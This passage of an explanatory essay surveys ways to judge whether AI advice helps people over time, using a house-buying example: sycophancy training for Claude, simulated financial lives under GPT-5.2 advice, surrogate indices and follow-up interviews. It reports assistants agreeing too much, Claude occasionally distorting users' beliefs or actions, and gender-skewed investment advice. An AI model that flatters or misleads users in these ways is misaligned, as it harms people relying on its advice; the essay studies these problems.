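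Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the same kinds of pressure. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In a test that began with real conversations where earlier versions had agreed too much, Opus 4.7 agreed too much on relationships about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data with the whole improvement.

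This kind of grading doesn't require knowing outcomes, so it is practical for advice on buying a house. But it measures how the assistant behaves, and a frank assistant can still be wrong. For example, it could firmly tell the buyer that she will get used to a drive she will always hate. The transcripts also don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what the person did next.

Sometimes users come back and say what happened. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, ranging from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more approval than usual. But when users seemed to have acted against their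 own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written, approval was lower than usual. Some users wrote that they immediately regretted it.

The change in approval resembles the one Liang and colleagues found among shoppers, but it occurred in real decisions. The evidence comes from a small, unrepresentative group, because few users rate conversations and fewer mention the outcome. However, people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still approved of the conversation, so a hindsight rating can miss a mistake that the person never recognises. For example, if the assistant wrongly convinced the home buyer that every house near her office was damp, she could remain grateful for its advice for years.

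### Asking experts

Another way to judge advice is to ask experienced people what results they expect from it. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit and compared popular replies with answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges give advice at work, for example as teachers, counsellors or fitness coaches, and didn't know who had written each answer. They ranked both models above the most popular human replies, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5 on most measures.

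But "likely long-term benefit" is still a prediction. Experts may predict better than the person asking, but a confident, well-organised answer could impress them too. The experts had also read only a short post about each person. A mortgage adviser could judge whether the home buyer can afford a loan, but would know little about how much she minds driving.

### Simulating a financial life

Financial outcomes are easier to simulate than happiness. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write to an AI about their finances. They then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89.

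At the start of each year, the simulation takes a person's age, job, income and savings. It picks a request written by someone in similar circumstances and replaces the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gives advice, and a second model converts it into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then draws the year's pay rises, job losses and investment returns at random, using patterns from American data. For example, a simulated 26-year-old earning $68,810 asks how to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. Following the advice, this person spends $44,378 and saves $17,845 that year.

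The advice was mostly sound by the standards of economic theory. Nearly everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and people mainly held diversified funds, with a smaller share in equities after 45. But the AI told people who lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It also recommended more equities when the same request was labeled as coming from a man. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

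Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that following the AI's answers left people with almost $100,000 less at age 60 when the requests came from those who hadn't used AI for financial advice before than when they came from those who had. A single piece of advice would not have revealed how this difference builds up.

The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice completely, which real people don't. It also requires an assumption about what people want. Choukhmane and colleagues compare the advice with the best choices for someone with a particular level of patience and attitude to risk. By that standard, the AI advised people as if they were unusually patient. Whether it told them to save too much depends on how much they care about spending now, which can't be measured with the simulation. Vereckey quotes Choukhmane as saying that there are no clear benchmarks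 for good financial advice.

Choukhmane and colleagues leave out housing, but much of their method would work for mortgages. A developer could simulate thousands of buyers who take the loan an assistant recommends, subject them to job losses and interest rate rises, and count how many have to sell their homes. This would be a good test of advice on how much to borrow, but it would not help an assistant choose between a home with a garden and one with a shorter drive.

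### Early signs of later results

Companies that can't wait for long-term results often predict them from early ones. They can combine several early measurements into a *surrogate index*, which is the long-term outcome that people with those measurements have usually had:

surrogate index = expected later outcome, given early measurements and background facts

Suppose a company wants to know which of two assistants gives better advice on buying houses. Three months after each buyer moves in, it asks whether their commute is worse than they expected. Earlier records show that buyers who say yes rate their lives 6.0 out of 10 on average after three years, while those who say no rate them 7.5. If 30% of the first assistant's buyers and 20% of the second's say yes, the predicted average ratings across all their buyers are 7.05 and 7.20, respectively. The company can use these predictions to choose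 the second assistant instead of waiting almost three more years for the actual ratings.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. The first is that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups, which the company can ensure by assigning the assistants at random. The second is that the early measurements capture everything about the assistant that affects the later outcome. This assumption would fail if the second assistant also encouraged larger mortgages, which may cause no trouble until interest rates rise. The third is that early measurements predict later outcomes in the same way for new buyers as for earlier ones. This would fail if the earlier buyers drove to work every day and the new ones drive twice a week.

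Hidden differences between people can also make long-term benefits look larger than they are, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows. If easy-going buyers both mind the drive less and are more satisfied with life, the records would exaggerate how much a better drive improves anyone's life. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, the early measurements improve while the long-term outcome gets worse. An assistant that praised every purchase could have this effect if its buyers were delighted at three months but struggling with their payments at three years.

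The method has worked in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on more than one month of data gave nearly the same estimates as revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that running more and shorter tests was probably worth the loss of reliability. That is sensible for a streaming service, which can correct a bad decision in its next test, but a later test would not undo the house purchases people made on an assistant's advice during a misleading one.

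These companies could also check their predictions because the later results arrived. For houses, somebody would first have to follow a large group of buyers for several years. Without such records, a company might use what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", which estimates the later effect on an outcome from the early effect on the same outcome, perhaps multiplied by a fixed number. This would have failed in Levitt's experiment, because there was no effect at two months to multiply into the gain at six. The later outcome also has to be one the buyer cares about. An index that predicted her continued use of the site would bring back the problem of using engagement as a target.

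### Going back to ask

Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after Claude has given them guidance. An interviewer could ask the home buyer what she bought, whether the advice affected her choice, and what she wishes she had known. Her answers could reveal problems nobody thought to measure, such as a road that floods every spring. They wouldn't show how she would have fared in the other house, and people embarrassed by a bad decision may not reply.

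A company could get round the missing comparison, at least on average, by giving similar buyers one of two assistants at random and interviewing both groups. Any average difference between the groups would then come from the assistants. The difficulty is the number of buyers required. A rough rule for a reliable comparison is:

buyers in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In Stutzer and Frey's German data, an hour's commute each way was associated with life satisfaction 0.20 points lower. If that is the true effect, and the better assistant spares one in ten buyers such a commute, average satisfaction rises by only 0.02 points. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, detecting that rise would take about 130,000 buyers in each group. The small average effect of any one decision may also partly explain why the UK trial found no gain in well-being.

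More specific questions need far fewer people. To detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of buyers who find the drive worse than expected, the company would need only about 300 in each group. It could ask the same buyers about their payments, their neighbours and the rooms they never use. A few hundred replies are enough to check a simulator, though too few to train a model in the usual way, since Liang and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each kind of advice. If the simulator predicts that 10% of buyers will find the drive worse than expected and 30% do, the developers know what to correct before they train the next assistant on it.
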